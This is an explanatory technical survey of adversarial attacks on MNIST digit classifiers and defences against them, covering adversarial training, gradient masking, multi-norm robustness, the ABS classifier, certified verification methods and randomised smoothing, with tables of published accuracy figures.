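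Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which means that the network's gradients are missing or misleading even though damaging changes exist. An easy way to produce it deliberately is to multiply all ten of an ordinary network's scores by 1,000. The highest-scoring digit stays the same, so the new network classifies every image as the old one did. But if the correct digit used to lead by 2 points, it now leads by 2,000, and the softmax gives it a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. All the derivatives of the loss are then exactly zero, so FGSM has no direction to move in and leaves the image unchanged. The network therefore appears perfectly robust, even though every adversarial example for the old network also fools the new one.

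Defensive distillation tries to protect a classifier by training a second network to reproduce the softened softmax outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image.

Some L2 attacks make the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L-infinity changes look more robust than it is. When Schott and colleagues tested it, a single gradient step failed on more than half the digits at any distance, and a many-step gradient attack needed a median L2 change of 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, needed only 1.4. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports a related effect in another MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. That network's gradients are close to zero in some regions, so an attack needs many more steps to make progress, and a tester who stops early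 will overestimate the network's robustness.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also miss small changes that fool a classifier. Schott and colleagues tested a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so they used a substitute derivative for the gradient attacks. One of these attacks fooled the network with a median L2 change of 1.0, while the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, needed 3.3. No single attack was best on every model they tested.

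An attack also has to account for any processing applied to the image before the network classifies it. Hummel and colleagues rounded attacked images to 16 grey levels, which raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56% at a budget of 0.15. But PGD had produced those images for the network without rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding could include it in the search, so accuracy against such an attacker may be lower.

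Testers can catch some of these problems by giving the attack more steps and random starts, trying changes that fool another network, and including attacks that use only the classifier's answers. They can also raise the limit on each pixel's change to 0.5, where a working L-infinity attack must reduce accuracy to about 10% or less. Passing these checks makes a robustness figure more credible, but only an exact search or a mathematical proof can show that no allowed change fools the classifier.

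## Training against deliberate changes, and what the networks learn from it

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images, recomputing the attack as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network that classified 89.3% of test digits correctly when their strongest attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3. An undefended network gets almost none right under the same attack. The defence works much less well against other kinds of change. Because the network is small, researchers could examine its workings and find out why.

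### How the training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each image:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The change δ may alter each pixel by at most ε. Training against such changes is a min-max problem, in which the attack maximizes the loss over δ and training minimizes that maximum over the network's weights. If the loss on an image is low for every allowed δ, no attack within this limit can succeed on that image.

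Nobody can solve either part exactly for a realistic network, so Mądry and colleagues alternate between approximate solutions. With a budget of 0.3, one round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD on each image for 40 steps of 0.01, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
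4. Find how that loss depends on the weights, and take one ordinary training step.

Each PGD step takes about as much work as an ordinary training step, so a round costs roughly 41 times as much as usual.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights may make a different alteration the worst one. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If δ is the worst alteration, a small step that lowers the loss at that δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an attack that finds the true worst case. ReLUs and PGD don't strictly meet those conditions, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

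The finished network gave these results at a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| The same PGD attack, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

The clean accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points below that of the same design with ordinary training. Schott and colleagues cite a later attack that lowered the accuracy under attack from 89.3% to 88.79%, so the original estimate was close to the accuracy measured under stronger L-infinity attacks.

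Training on FGSM images would take about a twentieth of the computation, but at a budget of 0.3 the resulting networks did poorly on clean digits and had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a narrow range of alterations, and a network can learn to recognise those without learning to resist others. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 90.9% of such images and 87.4% of clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. At smaller budgets the two attacks find similar changes, so FGSM is a more reasonable choice.

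The network also has to be large enough. Every image within 0.3 of a digit must get the same answer as the digit, which usually requires a more complicated boundary than separating unaltered digits does. Mądry and colleagues began with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Adversarial training could reach a lower loss with larger networks. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

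### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it responded to one pixel at a time instead of a 5-by-5 patch. With its bias and the ReLU, such a filter acts as a brightness threshold. Its output is zero for any pixel below a certain value and rises steadily above it.

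A simplified filter that outputs 1 for pixels above 0.5 and 0 for the rest shows why this helps. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower a fully inked one from 1 to 0.7. Both stay on their original side of the threshold, so the filter's output doesn't change. Grey pixels at the edge of a stroke are less safe because the attacker can move them across the threshold, for example by raising one from 0.4 to 0.7.

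The real thresholds are about 0.3 for two of the filters and 0.7 for the third, according to Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, who examined one of the published networks. One filter computes 1.34 × (x − 0.3) and replaces negative results with zero:

| Pixel | Output without attack | Values the attacker can reach | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
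| Blank (0) | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.27 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Full ink (1) | 0.94 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

The attacker can weaken the signal from an inked pixel but can't make a blank pixel produce any signal. Most of an MNIST image is blank, so these filters block most of the small changes that would otherwise add up.

The output layer had also changed, with biases that varied widely between digits. The pattern was very similar in two networks trained from different random weights. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack, and that the networks therefore became less likely to give those answers. They then tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

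Rounding every pixel to black or white, a cruder use of thresholds, was more successful. When Schott and colleagues trained a network on rounded images, it classified 98.5% of clean digits correctly and 64% under L-infinity attacks at 0.3, compared with 88% for the Mądry network. The median change that fooled the network was 0.34 in both cases. Rounding provides much of the benefit and takes almost no computation, but adversarial training adds further protection. Many of the rounded network's failures probably come from grey edge pixels, which an attacker can still push across the threshold.

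### Budgets above 0.3

The Mądry network's accuracy drops sharply once the budget exceeds 0.3. A likely reason is that an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can push every blank pixel past the lower threshold, and a typical digit image has hundreds of blank pixels.

The obvious remedy is to train with a larger budget. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the network at ten budgets and attacked each version at the budget used in its training:

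| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones, so a network that always answers 1 scores exactly 11.35%. Training collapsed at a budget of 0.4 and did no better at any larger budget.

Failure is unavoidable when the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5 or more, because every digit can then be turned into the same grey square. It is avoidable at 0.4, because in a purely black-and-white image the attacker can raise blank pixels no higher than 0.4 and lower inked ones no lower than 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, prove a similar result for a simplified model of black-and-white images, in which the best possible classifier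 loses no accuracy until the allowed change reaches 0.5.

Shaeiri and colleagues found that the problem at 0.4 was the starting point. From random weights, training barely reduced the loss. They instead took a network already trained at 0.3 and gave it five more passes at 0.4. Gradually raising the budget during training, by 0.01 per pass, worked slightly better:

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
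|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradual increase from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

These figures come from PGD with 200 steps. For the network trained at 0.3 and then 0.4, Shaeiri and colleagues also tried longer attacks and attacks that don't use gradients, and found no sign that the robustness was an illusion.

Their experiment at 0.5 shows how easily a network can seem more robust than it is. The network appeared to be 80% accurate under the attack used in training, although the true figure could not be much above 10%. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced its accuracy to 30%, and a version that used the gradient's actual values instead of only their signs lowered it to between 14% and 20%. Training had made the network resistant to one particular version of PGD, much as FGSM training makes a network resistant to FGSM.

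### Blind spots

The Mądry network is also sensitive to the shade of the background. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, slightly reduced the contrast of the test digits before attacking them. Their mildest change moved blank pixels from 0 to 0.05 and full ink from 1 to 0.95. The network still classified 98.3% of these digits correctly, but attacks with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 75.2% of the correctly classified digits, compared with 9.7% before the change.

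Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots. They argue that adversarial training protects a network only near its training images. Some evidence for this is that attacks on the original test digits succeeded more often when the digit was further from its five nearest training images, as measured by the network's internal features. However, reducing the contrast hardly changed these distances, so distance alone is a poor explanation for such a large loss of robustness.

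The thresholds fit the MNIST results better. With the background at 0.05, a budget of 0.3 allows the attacker to raise a blank pixel to 0.35, past the lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried 13 combinations of contrast, background and budget. Here are eight of them, in order of the highest value a blank pixel could reach:

| Background | Budget | Highest value of a blank pixel | Successful attacks |
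|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The other five combinations follow the same pattern. The attacker's success depends on the sum of the background and the budget. For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.21 does better on a background of 0.15 than one with a budget of 0.30 does on a background of 0.05.

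This doesn't contradict the 89.3% result, because the contrast change and the attack together can move a pixel by more than 0.3 from its original value. It does show that the protection is narrow. A scanner that produced a slightly grey background could remove most of it without noticeably reducing clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found blind spots on Fashion-MNIST, where a similar change raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 62.6% for a network trained at a budget of 0.1. It is less clear whether thresholds are responsible there.

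### Changes measured in other norms

The Mądry network is weak against attacks measured in other norms. Schott and colleagues found that the median L2 change needed to fool it was 1.4, barely above the ordinary network's 1.1. In L0 the median was four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network, so adversarial training had made the network weaker against this kind of attack.

Sharma and Chen reached a similar conclusion with attacks that keep the L1 norm small. This norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, so an L1 change of 10 can turn ten blank pixels into full ink. They computed changes on three undefended networks and tested the resulting images on the Mądry network. With an average L1 change of 34, the attack fooled it on 94.5% of digits. PGD fooled it on 99.9%, but only with an average L1 change of 270, which covered the image in obvious noise. Sharma and Chen therefore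 argue that the L-infinity norm alone is a poor measure of visible distortion.

The thresholds also explain why gradient attacks miss weaknesses that the Boundary Attack finds. A blank pixel is well below the threshold, where the filter's output is flat and its derivative is zero, so the gradient gives an attacker almost no information about which blank pixels to turn into ink. With an L2 budget of 2, Tramèr and Boneh measured 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. The missing gradient doesn't matter for L-infinity attacks at 0.3, which can't push a blank pixel past the threshold.

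The same caution applies to a result from Shaeiri and colleagues. Their network trained at 0.4 was about 60% accurate against PGD with an L2 budget of 5, twice as accurate as one trained at 0.3, but a Boundary Attack might give a much lower figure.

Schott and colleagues describe the Mądry network as overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, since the network resists the changes its designers trained it to resist. Schott and colleagues also object more broadly that the changes that fool the network make little sense to people. If it had learned what digits look like, an attacker should have to make a 3 start to resemble another digit to fool it.

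### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues designed their own classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), with this aim. ABS tries to redraw the image as each of the ten digits and chooses the digit that gives the best match.

To draw the digits, it uses ten variational autoencoders. Each of these is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a short code, here eight numbers, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Schott and colleagues trained each pair on a single digit, so the decoder for 3 learned to draw many styles of 3. They don't use the encoders for classification, because an attacker could fool an encoder like any other network. Instead, ABS searches for the best code directly:

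1. For each digit, draw images from 8,000 random codes and keep the code with the best score.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compare the best scores of the ten digits and answer with the highest.

If G_k(z) is the image that digit k's decoder draws from code z, the score is

score_k = max_z [ −‖G_k(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

The first term measures the squared L2 distance between the drawing and the input x, and σ sets its weight. The penalty discourages codes unlike those of typical training images.

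This design limits what a small L2 change can do. Suppose the best drawing of a 3 is a distance of 4 from the input and the best drawing of an 8 is a distance of 7. Leaving the penalties aside, a change of size 1 can raise the first distance to at most 5 and lower the second to no less than 6, so the answer is still 3. The attacker needs a change of at least 1.5 to make the two distances equal. An ordinary network has no built-in limit on how fast its scores can change.

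Schott and colleagues also tested a version that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and slightly adjusts each digit's score. The table gives accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks in each norm:

| Classifier | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Convolutional network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
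| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS does badly under L-infinity attacks because it relies on L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 8.4, far more than the median L2 change of 2.3 that is enough to fool it.

Rounding removes most of those small changes but creates a weakness in L2, because it can magnify changes to pixels near 0.5. A grey pixel at 0.45 needs an increase of only 0.05 to become full ink after rounding. An attacker who does this to 50 such pixels makes an L2 change of about 0.35, but the rounded image changes by about 7.1. Few digits are likely to have that many pixels so close to 0.5.

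The images that fool ABS often look like something between two digits, as Schott and colleagues intended. The method is slow because classifying one digit requires 80,000 trial drawings and 500 steps of gradient descent, whereas an ordinary network needs a single pass. The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the method reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered images.

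The robustness figures for ABS are less certain than those for the Mądry network, because an attacker can't compute exact gradients through the search for a code. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, and a better attack may still exist. They attacked ABS with estimated gradients, changes transferred from other networks, and methods that need only the classifier's answers. They also designed an attack for ABS that moves the image in small steps towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. In L2, this attack was slightly weaker than the best general attacks, leaving ABS with 85% accuracy rather than 83%.

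### Resisting several norms at once

Neither version of ABS does well in all three norms. If an attacker could choose the norm separately for each image, ABS would be at most 8% accurate and the rounded version at most 39%.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. In their example, each item has a label of plus or minus, one strong feature that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A tiny L-infinity change can reverse all the weak correlations, and an L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature.

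Suppose one attacker reverses the weak features of a plus, and another reverses the strong feature of a minus. Both items now have a strong feature that points to plus and weak features that point to minus. A classifier can't tell them apart, so any answer will be wrong for one of them. Its average accuracy against the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing. Real digits are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that MNIST has the same conflict.

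Tramèr and Boneh did find a conflict in their experiments. They trained the Mądry design against L-infinity changes of 0.3, L2 changes of 2 and L1 changes of 10. One network trained on all three attacked versions of each digit, and the other trained only on the most damaging version. The second did slightly better, with 52.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the three norms. Both networks had again learned thresholds, which hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks needed during training. As a result, the training included too few effective attacks in those norms.

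Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, obtained better results by combining the norms inside a single attack. At every step, their method calculates one possible move for each norm and takes whichever raises the loss most. It can therefore find damaging changes that three separate attacks would miss. They compared it with the earlier methods on the same network design:

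| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| All three attacked versions | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Most damaging version | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
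| Combined attack | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Training against the combined attack gives nearly the same L2 and L1 robustness as training for either norm alone, but L-infinity accuracy falls from 90.3% to 62.7%. The new network also has fewer threshold filters, which suggests that the training traded some of the easy L-infinity protection for robustness in the other two norms.

Maini and colleagues' versions of the two earlier methods scored lower than Tramèr and Boneh's, so the 58.4% is best compared with the other rows of this table. They ran most attacks from ten starting points, on the first 1,000 test images. Those images all come from the students' half of the test set, so accuracy on the full set might be somewhat higher. They didn't attack ABS again but quoted Schott and colleagues' results, which used different budgets.

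A network that resists several kinds of change separately may fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. It was 83.8% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each digit. When the attacker could combine a smaller pixel change with a smaller movement, its accuracy fell to 62.6%.

Networks still have difficulty resisting attacks in several norms at once. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds lower robust accuracy on MNIST when training and attacks cover L1, L2 and L-infinity together. Other researchers now study the problem on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where *S2O* (2026) reports a new best result against attacks in any of the three norms. Its method adds a term to the training objective based on the statistics of the network's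 weights.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks many published defences under four norms. A network trained against L-infinity changes came first in that norm but in the bottom half in the other three. Another, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity together, was near the top in L0 and L1 but only 15th in L-infinity. But on ImageNet, three networks ranked near the top in all four norms, so doing well in one norm doesn't always mean doing badly in another.

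## Proving that no small change can alter the answer

Measured accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example in which PGD failed to make a small network misclassify an 8, despite running 200 steps from each of ten random starts with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the 8 as a 2.

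Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which somebody has proved that the network gives the correct digit under every change within the budget. It is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy against such changes, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the proofs are sound, no later attack can reduce certified accuracy, and a better method of proof can only raise it.

For each wrong digit k, the margin is the correct digit's score minus the score of k. The network is safe on an image if all nine margins stay positive for every allowed change. The hard part of the proof is finding the smallest value each margin can take.

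### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The method that needs the least computation starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2, and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.3). The margin is the first unit minus the second.

| Quantity | No change | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
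|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| First unit | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Second unit | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lowest possible margin, by this method | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |

At a budget of 0.05 the bound is positive, which proves that the answer can't change. At 0.1 the bound is negative and the proof fails. But the true margin is 0.3 for every input within either budget, because both units stay above zero and subtracting one from the other cancels x1 − x2. The bound is too low because the method computes a separate range for each unit. At 0.1, it combines the first unit's lowest value, which occurs when x1 − x2 is 0.4, with the second unit's highest value, which occurs when x1 − x2 is 0.8. No single input gives both values.

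A failed proof of this kind doesn't show that the image is vulnerable. One remedy is a tighter method that tracks how the units depend on each other. Another is to train the network so that crude ranges are enough to complete the proof.

In a full-sized layer with weights W and biases b, the calculation uses the centre c and half-width r of each range:

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

Here |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

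### Exact methods

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. A unit is ambiguous if the allowed changes can make its input either positive or negative. In the tiny network, no unit is ambiguous until the budget exceeds 0.15. At a budget of 0.2, x1 − x2 can range from 0.2 to 1.0, so the second unit's input can range from −0.1 to 0.7.

An exact method considers both cases. If the second unit is on, the margin is 0.3. If it is off, the margin is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2. The smallest margin is therefore 0.2, which proves the answer, whereas interval bounds give −0.5. Twenty ambiguous units can have more than a million combinations. Good software rules out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with network size.

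Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017. It adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. As Xu, Li and colleagues explain in *Conv-Reluplex*, Reluplex lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input implies, corrects these mismatches as it searches, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. It ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

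Xu and colleagues applied Reluplex to only the fully connected layers of a convolutional network for MNIST. For one image of a 6, they proved that the answer stays the same when each value entering those layers changes by up to 0.2. With changes of up to 0.3, the network could answer 5. Those values are internal features that the network computes from the image, so the proof doesn't cover changes to the pixels.

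Tjeng and colleagues use mixed-integer programming instead. Each ambiguous unit gets a variable that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and all the other constraints are linear. A general-purpose solver looks for the smallest margin. Gowal and colleagues gave this solver ten minutes per image, tried a method that needs less computation if it ran out of time, and counted any image still undecided as a failure. On one small network trained to be easy to certify, the solver ran out of time on 58 of the 10,000 test images at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, so timeouts lowered the certified accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points.

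### Convex relaxations

A convex relaxation avoids splitting units into cases by allowing each ambiguous unit slightly more freedom than it really has. Wong and Kolter's version uses straight lines. If a unit's input s lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

These limits form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. For the second unit of the tiny network at a budget of 0.2, the upper limit is 0.875 × (x1 − x2 − 0.2). The margin is then at least 0.125 × (x1 − x2) + 0.175, which is never below 0.2. This matches the exact answer. In a large network, though, the extra freedom that the triangles allow can add up across many units and make the proof fail.

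Raghunathan and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks the products of pairs of values in the network. It can therefore rule out combinations that the triangles allow, but it is very slow. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports about 35 minutes to check each wrong digit for an MNIST image, or more than five hours if all nine need checking.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. In the same tests, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the linear method certified 42% of digits for a network trained to be certified by the semidefinite method, and 88% for a network of the same design trained to be certified by the linear method. Low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the proof method doesn't suit the network.

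*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that tracks only the products likely to matter most. It also runs faster methods first and uses slower ones only for the wrong digits that remain unresolved. On a fully connected MNIST network, this approach matched the semidefinite method's certified accuracy in up to 86% less time.

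The leading general tool, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxation with exact search. It computes linear bounds and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits ambiguous units into separate cases. With unlimited time it would reach an answer for every image, but testers usually stop it after a few minutes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed 300 seconds per image on MNIST in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

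### Training a network to be certified

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that networks trained on PGD images were 98.97% accurate under attack at a budget of 0.1 and 93.83% at 0.3. They put the networks' certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and nobody has proved that the networks are as robust as the attack results suggest, though they may well be.

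Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. Gowal and colleagues use interval bounds to build a worst-case set of scores, with the correct digit at its lowest possible score and the other nine at their highest. Their loss is

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then gradually raises the budget and lowers κ, usually to one half. The slow start matters because the ranges are enormous in an untrained network. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) calculates that, with a common choice of random starting weights, a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs makes the ranges about 45 times wider on average. Smaller starting weights, along with other changes to keep the ranges stable, gave good results on MNIST after 70 passes through the training data, compared with 100 or 200 for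 earlier methods.

This training favours networks that don't depend on large values cancelling out. For example, if the tiny network had only its first unit, interval bounds at a budget of 0.1 would guarantee a margin of 0.4. Gowal and colleagues checked how well their networks had adapted by comparing interval bounds with mixed-integer programming, which is much slower. At a budget of 0.3, interval bounds left 8.21% of test images uncertified, and mixed-integer programming left 8.05%.

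Interval training is also fast. One pass on a small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for training with Wong and colleagues' linear relaxation.

At larger budgets, training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks than training with looser ones. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) finds that training with linear relaxations keeps the weights small, which probably leaves the network too little capacity. Mao and colleagues also cite evidence that tighter bounds make the loss change less smoothly, which makes training harder. The 2019 paper's method, CROWN-IBP, uses interval bounds for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final scores, then usually shifts to interval bounds alone as training proceeds.

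Most recent methods combine interval bounds with attacks:

- SABR runs an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small region around the altered image it finds.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.
- MTL-IBP adds the loss on attacked images to the interval loss, with a chosen weight for each.
- AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the network to give the same outputs on attacked images as an adversarially trained network gives on clean ones, and adds the interval loss.

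With these methods, a low training loss no longer proves anything about the training images, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### How certified accuracy has improved

The table shows accuracy at three L-infinity budgets. The networks and verifiers differ between rows, so some of the improvement may come from better proofs or larger networks.

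| Budget | Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Linear relaxation | 2018 | 98.92% | 96.33% |
| 0.1 | Interval bounds | 2018 | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| 0.1 | TAPS | 2025 | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| 0.1 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| 0.3 | Linear relaxation | 2018 | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| 0.3 | Interval bounds | 2018 | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 2019 | 98.18% | 92.98% |
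| 0.3 | TAPS | 2025 | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| 0.3 | AD-CERT | 2026 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| 0.3 | Interval bounds, retuned | 2026 | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| 0.4 | Interval bounds | 2018 | 98.34% | 85.12% |
| 0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 2019 | 97.83% | 87.94% |
| 0.4 | Interval bounds, smaller starting weights | 2021 | 97.80% | 89.18% |
| 0.4 | CROWN-IBP, adjustable units | 2021 | 97.64% | 89.39% |

The TAPS figures are from the 2025 version of *CTBENCH*. The last row is a result by Lyu and colleagues, quoted in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons don't include a budget of 0.4.

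Most of the progress at a budget of 0.3 came in 2018, when interval training replaced linear relaxation. The top three methods at that budget now differ by at most five images out of 10,000, and one of them is the 2018 method with better settings. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has probably reached a limit on this test.

They also warn that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on held-out training images of CIFAR-10 instead, the results were worse. They didn't repeat this check on MNIST. The MNIST figures may be slightly too high for the same reason, though the proof for each test image remains valid.

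For the best networks, certified accuracy is now close to accuracy under attack. At a budget of 0.1, Melis and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 98.53% and an accuracy under attack of 98.55%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within two images. At a budget of 0.3, it lies between 93.98% and 94.64%. Its teacher, an adversarially trained network, was 93.83% accurate under attack at that budget, so on MNIST a provable guarantee doesn't require giving up resistance to known attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points.

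This advantage may not extend to other norms. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) finds that interval training gives the lowest error on MNIST under L-infinity attacks, but adversarial training does better under L2 attacks at every budget tested.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees in L2 and works with a network of any size or design. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

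If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the correct digit on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, give the guaranteed L2 distance as

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a guarantee of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. The method works because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't remove a clear majority.

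Testers can't try every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which tests a faster variant on photographs, samples up to 100,000 copies per image and typically allows a 0.1% chance of error. With the standard method, even if the network classified all 100,000 copies correctly, the lower limit on p would be about 0.99993 and the guarantee about 3.8σ.

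The network also has to recognise digits under heavy noise, so researchers train it on noisy images. Jeong and colleagues adjust this training to each image. When the network often gets an image's noisy copies wrong, they train it on the easier copies, and when it is nearly always right, they search for especially harmful noise. On MNIST and several other datasets, this increased the distance within which the answer is guaranteed not to change.

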